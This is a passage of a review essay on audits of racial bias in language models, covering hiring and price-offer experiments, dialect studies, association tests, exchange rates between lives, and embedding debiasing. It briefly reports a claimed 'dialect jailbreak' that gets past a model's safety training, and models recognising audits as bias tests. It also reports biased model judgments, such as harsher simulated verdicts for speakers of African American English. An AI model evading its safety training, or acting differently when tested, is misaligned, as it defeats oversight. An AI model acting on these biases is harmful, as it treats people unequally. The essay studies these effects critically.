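| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
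| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

(Gao and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, a year before its actual release.)

### The reversal after GPT-3.5

All 13 later models leaned towards Black names, but only seven of the gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Those of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast did not, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini's, were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

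In percentage points, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91 percent of candidates, while the employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one in ten. GPT-3.5-turbo called back candidates with White names only about 2 percent more often than those with Black names, compared with 50 percent more often for those employers. The audit doesn't show how large the gap would be if GPT-3.5-turbo had to be as selective as an employer with few interviews to offer.

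Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equality and then, as developers refined it, back towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and about zero in 2026. The full table fits it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta released the two Llama models only four months apart, yet the smaller one had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger one had almost none. The older generation also includes only one model.

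The researchers found that models favouring white names also tended to favour men. Post-training could explain this if it shifted both preferences together. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that significantly favoured either white names or men. Among the other 12 models with results for both race and sex, the correlation calculated from the researchers' tables is about −0.07, which is close to zero. Running the same audit on one model before and after post-training would test the post-training explanation directly.

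Names may still affect individual decisions when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, favoring each race almost equally often. It called back so few people that, for roughly 45 percent of them, it rejected a candidate who was identical except for the name. Random variation between runs may explain some of this, because a model's answers can vary even at settings meant to prevent it. Such a model doesn't discriminate by race on average, but its choice between equally qualified people is close to arbitrary.

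### Why the audits disagree

Other audits of GPT-3.5 have reached different conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies that had the same version, 0613, assess résumés. One found extensive racial bias and the other found none. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested a later version, 0125, and found a bias in favour of minority names. The change of version might explain why their result differs from that of Gao and colleagues, but it can't explain the disagreement over version 0613, so the tasks must also matter.

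Gaebler and colleagues used much more detailed files. Each of their 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district included a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, although the differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interview, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. It also persisted when they changed the job's location to a mostly white district in West Virginia, so the model was probably not just matching teachers' race to that of the district's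 pupils.

At the other extreme, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, gave models almost no information about a person except a name. They asked GPT-4 for advice in 42 situations, using 40 names and repeating each request 100 times. In one group of prompts, a buyer asked how much to offer a named seller. The table shows the average offer GPT-4 suggested for sellers with Black names, then for sellers with white names.

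| Item | No details | Description | Description and market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

When the request gave no details about a bicycle, GPT-4's suggested offer was about twice as high for white names as for Black names. Most of this difference came from the names of white men, for which GPT-4 suggested $226 on average, compared with $86 for Black men, $81 for white women and $61 for Black women. Once the request included the market value, the racial gap disappeared for the bicycle and almost disappeared for the other items. When it had little other information, GPT-4 seems to have based its offers partly on what the name suggested.

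More information does not always reduce these gaps, however. GPT-4 suggested similar offers to Black and white sellers of a house when it had no details of the property, but its offers differed by about $27,000 when it was given a description. Some of its answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. For a Chicago city council election, GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates the same 43 percent chance of winning when the prompt described only their background. After the researchers added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates were 45 percent for Black names and 52 percent for white ones. A bicycle's market value almost determines what to offer for it, but the amount a candidate has raised leaves much more room for assumptions about who wins elections.

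GPT-4 also disadvantaged Black people in most of the other scenarios, but in basketball it predicted higher rankings for players with Black names. Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in five other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. So not every model after GPT-3.5 favours Black people. A model might favour a Black candidate in a yes-or-no hiring decision and still suggest offering a Black seller less for a car.

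A newer test of car prices found almost no difference. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. They asked it 25,000 times what price to offer a car buyer, using 125 names, first alone and then with the buyer's race and sex stated. Only one of their four comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that chance could not easily explain. When the prompt stated race, Jev's average price was $12.30 lower for Black buyers than for white buyers, on a car costing about $29,500.

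Jev does respond to some irrelevant information. In another part of the study, the researchers asked for a shoplifter's sentence and mentioned an unrelated roll of two dice. As the total rose from 2 to 12, the average sentence rose from 6.3 to 6.8 months. That increase is about 8 percent of the range of available sentences, while the racial difference in car prices was about 0.6 percent of the price range. However, the car prompt described every buyer as a bank systems analyst who lived in an affluent neighbourhood and had arranged financing. With those details, a name adds little information about a buyer's wealth, so the result may not apply to a prompt without them.

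### Names, other cues and the form of the question

Résumés can signal race in several ways, and audits that use different signals may get different results. Keita and colleagues added a name, pronouns, group memberships and, for some groups, a language to 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and asked five models to estimate a salary. In one set of 30 comparisons between racial groups, 19 differences were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. Overall, the models ranked Asian versions highest and white and Native American versions lowest.

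That ranking may not show a bias against white candidates, because the salary estimates may compare people with a visible minority identity to people with no visible racial identity. When the researchers asked four models to identify each candidate's group, the models correctly identified the white versions in only 8 percent of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. They correctly identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98.5 percent of the time. The Asian versions also mentioned a language, which an employer could reasonably value.

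An audit that averaged men and women together could also report little or no racial gap, even if Black men were at a disadvantage. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question explains the disagreement. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 files for each field under 40 names. The models rated the files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions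 about them and ranked them in groups of four.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the overall callback rate was 56 percent, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. To check that their method could find a bias, the researchers planted artificial biases in the rankings. The method detected the larger ones but could not reliably detect the smallest, so these results rule out large racial gaps more firmly than small ones.

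One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. The hiring files may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. A slight preference can change a yes-or-no decision only for a candidate close to the model's cutoff, so it would have changed fewer decisions if Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 files included few borderline candidates.

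Models might recognise an audit and change their behaviour. When four candidates' files were identical except for names suggesting different races, all five models ranked the candidates equally every time. In open-ended answers, the models described 89 percent of such requests as tests of fairness or bias. But they also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications, the models described only 2 percent of requests as bias tests, and there was still no significant racial gap.

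The order of the list had the largest effect. The first candidate gained 0.11 of a place on average, about twice the largest racial or sex difference in standardised terms, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that order matters more. A mistake in a check on the wording of the request also shows why pairing is necessary. Black names scored about 0.4 points lower than white ones, but only because they had ended up on weaker applications. The gap disappeared when the researchers distributed the names evenly.

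### Patients with the same symptoms

Medical audits are harder to interpret because some diseases are more common in some groups. A different answer may reflect sound medicine, a stereotype, or an exaggeration of a real difference. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. GPT-4 described a Black patient 97 percent of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, but white people get it far more often than those answers suggest.

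Other errors have no medical justification. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write reports on 200 patients, varying the patients' race. They found significant racial disparities in the diagnoses for 21 patients and bias in the restated medical histories for 16. In one example, the model associated Black men with a safari trip to South Africa that was not in their records.

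Results also depend on the medical task. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found 11 studies that examined race. In one, GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced scans for patients from underrepresented groups, while in another, its diagnoses were about equally accurate across racial groups. A model can identify an illness correctly and still recommend worse care. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* mentions an earlier test in which white patients received better treatment recommendations than Black patients with identical clinical facts.

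More recent results for emergency patients are encouraging. When the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit rated how urgently each patient needed care on a five-point scale, the ratings for patients with Black and white names differed by only 0.003 points. When the models ranked patients against each other, the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a modest gap. There is less evidence about mental illness, where diagnosis relies more on the patient's account and less on laboratory tests. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed 1,152 matched cases that varied race and other traits, and described demographic bias in psychiatric diagnosis as underexplored.

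### People who follow biased advice

A biased recommendation does little harm if the person who receives it corrects the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people do this. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the US. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified members of one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

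The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias exactly. Without its advice, participants choosing for well-paid jobs favoured the white candidates 49 percent of the time. When it recommended only the white candidates, the figure rose to 90 percent, and when it recommended only the others, the figure fell to 9 percent. The researchers also tried a milder bias, based on how some real models rank résumés. Participants who saw this advice favoured white candidates 75 percent of the time, very close to the rate at which the simulated AI recommended them, so they corrected the milder bias even less than the extreme one.

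Even participants who later rated the advice as poor followed it in some conditions. Participants who took an implicit association test before reviewing the résumés seemed to be about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

These figures probably overstate the effect on experienced recruiters. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and the advice gave them a quick way to break a tie. The researchers did not test whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. They also discarded rounds in which participants chose the unqualified person, and all the candidates had men's names.

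The 90 percent figure also describes how people respond to a strong bias, but most chatbots tested in hiring audits have a much weaker one. A recruiter who copied every decision of a model with a gap of one percentage point would reproduce that same gap. The experiment shows that human review may not reduce it.

### What a changed name leaves out

A name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. The low offer for Lakisha Washington's bicycle might reflect an assumption that she is poor, and a working-class white name might have lowered the offer too. Salinas and colleagues accept that their design measures the effect of a name, not of race itself, but they see the gaps as evidence that a model's advice affects racial groups unequally, whatever the reason. To separate the effects of race and class, researchers could compare Black and white names that people associate with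 the same social class, or state each person's occupation and income, as the prompt for Jev partly did.

Most of these studies also test a model on its own with a short, artificial prompt. Gao and colleagues showed models job advertisements that contained only the company, job title, location and date. An employer would add a job description and its own instructions, and might use other software to filter or rank the applicants. Realistic context can change the results considerably. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which it produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. None of the hiring audits described here tested a commercial screening product such as Workday's, which is now the subject of a discrimination lawsuit.

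An employer's cutoff can change which group does better. Gaebler and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate the 801 teaching applications with their original names. If only applicants with a score of 5 advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than white ones. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cutoff of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and the differences could reflect real differences in qualifications, which a paired audit deliberately removes, but these rates determine who gets an interview.

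Software that deleted every name would pass a name audit perfectly, but it could still respond to other clues about race. Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues from applicants' files, and the selection rates changed little. They then trained a simple statistical model on the edited files, and it could still predict the applicants' race quite accurately. For example, an applicant's dialect in the interview transcript could still act as a proxy for race.

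## Experiments with dialect, word association and forced choices

Many Black Americans speak and write African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In "she be working", for example, "be" means she works regularly, whether or not she is at work now. A model that has learned this grammar can connect it with race even when nobody mentions race.

Sociolinguists measure prejudice against a dialect with the matched guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge each speaker's character. In the strictest version, the same person records both dialects, so only the dialect can explain a difference in the ratings. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. Resnik's argument relies on this experiment.

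They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or another adjective. For an adjective x, the score is:

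q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | AAE tweet) ÷ P(x | standard tweet)]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE. If "lazy" had a probability of 2 percent after every AAE tweet and 1 percent after every translation, q would be the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01 percent. The score therefore shows the relative effect of dialect on the adjective's probability, but not how often the model would call anyone lazy.

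The researchers also compared AAE and standard tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. Their main results combine both comparisons, so differences in topic may have contributed to them, but the researchers report that the two comparisons agreed overall.

### Overt praise and covert stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They compared the results with a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives from a list to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three adjectives were among the five chosen most often to describe Black Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys.

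The models gave very different answers when the prompt named Black people. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models whose post-training used human ratings. The adjectives they associated most strongly with Black people were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those for speakers of AAE were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in an experiment. But the people surveyed were responding to a group's name, whereas the models were responding to a dialect. A fair comparison would ask people to judge the people who wrote the same tweets, and they might judge them harshly too. In one earlier experiment that the researchers cite, listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE. The study provides good evidence that the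 models associate the dialect with harsh stereotypes, but much weaker evidence that these are worse than people's own.

The dialect also affected simulated decisions. On average, the models were slightly less likely to name any occupation after an AAE tweet. They linked AAE least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the link with AAE accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the occupations' prestige, so prestige explains only part of the pattern. The models also linked AAE strongly with singers, musicians and comedians, which fits another stereotype.

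In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants whose statement was in AAE and 62.1 percent of those whose statement was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder and the models had to choose between death and life imprisonment, they chose death in 27.7 percent of cases for AAE and 22.8 percent for Standard American English. The statements were the same tweets as before, unrelated to any crime. Hofmann and colleagues left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. The gaps may be smaller in a case with real evidence, just as GPT-4's racial gap in bicycle offers disappeared once the request included the market value.

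To test whether the models were biased against all non-standard writing, the researchers tried Appalachian English, a dialect of the mountains of the eastern US, and text with artificial errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from standard English could adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as the habitual "be", also triggered the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

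### Names and dialect in 19 newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all newer than GPT-4. Researchers and companies increasingly use such models to label large numbers of texts, for example by tone or by the author's character. Törnberg asked the models yes-or-no labelling questions of this kind, and told them to answer yes if a description was more likely than not to be true.

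For the experiment on names, Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions with a gap for a first name. One continues, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models gave about 4 million answers to 39 questions about these people. In the experiment on dialect, they gave 144,402 answers to 16 questions about texts in AAE and in Standard American English. The table shows how the average share of yes answers changed, in percentage points.

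| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the person poor? | +0.5 | +7.8 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, and rated speakers of African American English as less hireable than speakers of Standard American English. Arab names raised hireability by 7.6 points and Asian names by 3.0, while Hispanic names made almost no difference. But minority names made the models' judgements less favourable on some other traits. The models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined and slightly more likely to call them aggressive. Asian names made the models more likely to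 call a person intelligent but less likely to call them a leader.

The results for dialect are much stronger than those for names. The dialect gap in professional tone was statistically significant in every model, and the gap in hireability was significant in 14. The hireability advantage for Black names was not significant in any single model, though the advantage for Arab names was significant in 12. Only 116 of the 2,964 tests on names showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

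Törnberg relies partly on the agreement between models, but all the models read the same texts with the same names, so a quirk in either could skew their answers in the same direction. The list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the list of Arab names includes Rajesh, Arlene and Alain. The dialect results also rest on few texts, despite the large number of answers. Törnberg used 15 pairs of introductions for 14 of the questions, including all those in the table, and 20 pairs of angry or frustrated messages for the questions about anger and toxicity.

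### Why names and dialect might differ

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. Testing hiring decisions for bias about names only requires changing the name. Bias against a dialect is harder to detect because the test requires two texts with the same meaning but different grammar. Training might therefore have led models to overcorrect for names in hiring, while leaving their reactions to AAE and their broader stereotypes about names mostly unchanged.

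This explanation fits the reversal in the hiring audits after GPT-3.5, but Törnberg did not test it by comparing models before and after post-training. Names and dialect also differ in strength as cues, because replacing a name changes one word and rewriting a text in AAE changes its grammar throughout. A model that nobody had trained to treat names fairly might still react more to the dialect.

Some of the difference may also come from the questions. "Professional tone" describes writing, and many people use the phrase to mean formal, standard English. A model that answers no for a text with "ain't" and dropped g's may be classifying the text's level of formality without judging the writer. Törnberg replies that AAE follows rules as fully as any other variety, so linguistics gives no reason to consider it less professional. That is a good argument against the convention, but a model can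 describe the convention correctly without having a low opinion of the speaker.

The other answers help separate these possibilities. AAE lowered the share of yes answers by 68.8 points on "educated speaker", but by only 6.1 points on whether the person had attended university. If the first gap reflected a judgment that the speakers lacked education, the second should have been larger, unless yes answers to the university question were rare for both dialects. So style probably accounts for a large part of the biggest gaps.

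Style cannot explain everything, though, because the models also made judgements about the speakers that nothing in the content of the texts supports. They were 17.9 points less likely to call the AAE speakers intelligent. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, linked none of the standard introductions with prison, but 22 percent of the AAE versions. It answered yes on drug use for 0.4 percent of the standard introductions and 26.9 percent of the AAE versions.

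Hireability falls between the two. An employer may want staff to write formal English to customers, and a model's answers may reflect that. Researchers could measure how much of the 30.5 points this explains by adding casual texts in Standard American English and formal texts in AAE, and by asking about jobs that involve no writing.

The yes-or-no format can also exaggerate a small change in a model's estimate. If a model put the chance that someone was hireable at 52 percent after the standard text and 49 percent after the AAE text, its answer would change from yes to no, although its estimate had moved by only 3 points. The gaps measure how often the dialect changed an answer, which matters to anyone who uses these answers as data, but not how much it changed the models' estimates.

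### Stating an identity and comparing two speakers

A user's dialect might affect the help a chatbot gives as well as its opinion of the user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models to complete sentences on race, religion, politics and gender. Some prompts included a short biography saying the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no biography and gave the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or Standard American English.

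One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. Refusals nearly disappeared when the instruction was in AAE, and the answers became slightly more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets past the model's safety training.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that requests in AAE drew fewer refusals mainly because they came without a biography. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 of roughly 2,200 requests from the user who claimed to be Black, 116 of the requests in AAE, and 95 of those in Standard American English with no biography. The difference between users who said they were Black and users who said they were white remains, but it comes from one small model,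 and the other model never refused.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, returned to the 2,019 pairs of tweets. They asked three models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness, first one at a time and then in pairs. They divided the average difference between the two versions by the standard deviation of the differences:

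d = average of (standard rating − AAE rating) ÷ standard deviation of those differences

When the models rated the tweets separately, d for "articulation" was between 0.59 and 0.69, a moderate effect in favour of Standard American English. The effect was smaller for most other traits. The gaps generally grew when the models were given both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effects rose by about half on average. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants might therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each applicant alone. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such pattern for names, so the increase may be specific to dialect. It may also depend on the model, since it was smaller or absent in other versions of Llama.

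The researchers also told the models which dialect each tweet was in, which widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more positive when a prompt was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named Black people, whereas the prompts in this study named a dialect. A model could have learned to praise Black people when a prompt mentions them and still treat "AAVE", another name for AAE, as a label for bad English. Both results are compatible with that, and together they suggest that the protection from post-training is narrow.

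### Word association

Researchers can look for hidden stereotypes without using dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to eight language models. Because they could not time a model's reactions, they gave it a mixed list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each one. The score is:

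bias = (unpleasant words among those marked "black" ÷ all words marked "black") + (pleasant words among those marked "white" ÷ all words marked "white") − 1

The score averages 0 for random answers and is 1 for a perfect stereotype. GPT-4 labeled eight unpleasant words "black" and eight pleasant words "white", for a score of 1. If it had given two words of each kind the opposite label, its score would have been 6/8 + 6/8 − 1, or 0.5. Yet on an ordinary test of bias, whose questions lacked the information needed to answer them, GPT-4 had correctly declined to guess 98 percent of the time.

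Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in 19. The bias was strongest for race. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the same test to medical topics and also found the highest average bias score for race, at 0.61. In both studies, larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones.

These scores probably overstate the strength of the association. The instructions didn't allow a word to be marked "neither", so a model with a very slight leaning could give perfectly stereotyped answers by following it every time. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race, as in "a black mood". The bias was weaker when Bai and colleagues used African names instead of the word "black", and it disappeared for Asian and Hispanic names.

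To see whether the associations affected decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of a Black and a white candidate and then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. When they asked about one person at a time, GPT-4's decisions were less biased. A one-point rise in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4 did the association and decision tasks in the same conversation, and the researchers had matched the content of the two tasks, so the first answer may have influenced the second. They acknowledge that the close match limits what can be concluded from the result about real decisions.

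Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change the result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the association test with 15 of the stereotypes. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
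| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude results are the clearest evidence, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI figures come from two models that may differ in other ways. Of all the stereotypes, reasoning reduced the link between race and guilt the most. It had almost no effect on the link between skin tone and unpleasant words, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

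Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which tends to appear with bad things, and "restore", which tends to appear with good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model, so it does not weaken all word associations. It may give some models a chance to apply what post-training taught them about stereotypes. Those models might still hold the same associations and only stop acting on them in this test. That would still be an improvement for users if it carried over to other tasks.

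### Exchange rates between lives

The forced choices that have attracted the most attention concern life and death. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much the models valued each one. They assume that an outcome's value to the model varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model prefers outcome X to outcome Y is then:

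P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a difference of 1 into 84 percent. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that best fit all the choices. The researchers include different quantities of the same good, such as 1, 10 or 100 lives in a given group, and fit a curve to the values:

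value of N lives = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal value. If both groups have the same a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, GPT-4o's choices placed a lower value on lives in the United States than on lives in China, and a lower value on lives in China than on lives in Pakistan.

In October 2025 the pseudonymous author Arctotherium used the method to compare racial groups. GPT-5 appeared to value white lives about a twentieth as much as the lives of other groups. This is the opposite direction from the word association test, in which models favoured "white" over "black".

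A mild preference can produce a rate of 20 to 1, even though that rate suggests an extreme one. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the difference in value between one life from each group must be about 3a. Suppose that the denominator in the formula for P is 1. At the same exchange rate of 20, the model saves the non-white person over the white person 93 percent of the time if a is 0.5 (a difference of 1.5), but only 62 percent of the time if a is 0.1 (a difference of 0.3).

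The rates can match because the number of people also has little effect on the second model's choices. It would choose to save 20 white people over one white person only 62 percent of the time. An exchange rate compares the effect of race with the effect of quantity, so a model that handles quantities badly can have a huge rate without a strong racial preference. To interpret the figure for GPT-5, a reader also needs to see the underlying choices, especially those between equal numbers of people.

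Critics have objected that the rates change with the wording of the question, while stable values should not depend much on phrasing. They also say it is unclear what the choices measure. A model forced to choose between two outcomes might compare the worth of the people, or it might base its choice on which group usually receives less help. It might also pick the outcome that would be more welcome as news. Only the first would mean that the model values a white life less, although the second could still lead it to treat people unequally.

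Mazeika has said that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. Apsel and Jones found a similar effect in Claude and OpenAI's models. This suggests that the most extreme rates describe a model's quick answers and may not apply when it reasons first. They could still apply when a business turns reasoning off to save time or money.

Forced choices also rule out saying that the two options are equal, which might be the fair answer. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit could declare ties, and always did when applications differed only in the name. Without that option, they would have had to choose one candidate, and a consistent way of breaking ties could have looked like a racial preference.

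In the same study, models rated emergency patients as almost equally urgent whether they had Black or white names, which is the closest evidence on how models act. A model that valued white lives at a twentieth of others, and acted on it, should have rated the white patients as much less urgent. The result does not refute Arctotherium's, because it came from other models and the prompts gave names and symptoms instead of stating race. But it gives good reason to doubt that an exchange rate predicts how a model will treat patients. The dialect experiments deserve more weight as evidence about conduct, because people write to chatbots in AAE and companies use models to judge what people write.

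## Experiments that try to remove racial bias

The best-known early attempt to remove a social bias from language software concerned gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec, a program that turns words into vectors as GloVe does. Simple arithmetic with these vectors can complete analogies. It completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers used the vectors to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. In 29 of the analogies, at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype.

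To remove the bias, the researchers first had to find it. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and calculated the single direction that best summarised the ten differences. Call this direction g, a vector of length 1. For any word vector w, the product w · g measures how far the word leans towards the female or the male end. The researchers then gave every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", a new vector:

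w′ = (w − (w · g)g) ÷ ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The top line subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g, and the division restores its length to 1. If vectors had only two numbers and g pointed along the first, the word (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8) and then (0, 1). A further step places pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distances from every neutral word, such as "babysit". That step also loses some real distinctions, since people speak of "grandfathering" a regulation but not of "grandmothering" one.

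Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the bias could be recovered after the correction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors and had a program sort the corrected versions into two clusters, without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. A second program, trained on 1,000 corrected words, predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correction had removed one direction out of 300 and barely changed the distances between neutral words.

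Both tests used the words with the strongest leanings, and a hiring tool wouldn't necessarily use a leaning just because a program can recover it. But using it could help a tool trained on biased decisions match those decisions. Gonen and Goldberg point out that such a tool could learn to rank résumés with typically male words higher even if "he" and "she" were removed from its data. The first step is also harder for race, because English has many pairs of words that differ only in gender, but the obvious pair for race, "black" and "white", has other meanings.

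### Instructions that fail in realistic conditions

The simplest remedy for a chatbot's bias is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested this in 2025 by adding four anti-bias instructions to audits that compared paired résumés, using names to signal race and sex. On short, bare prompts like those in earlier audits, the instructions brought the gaps between groups close to zero.

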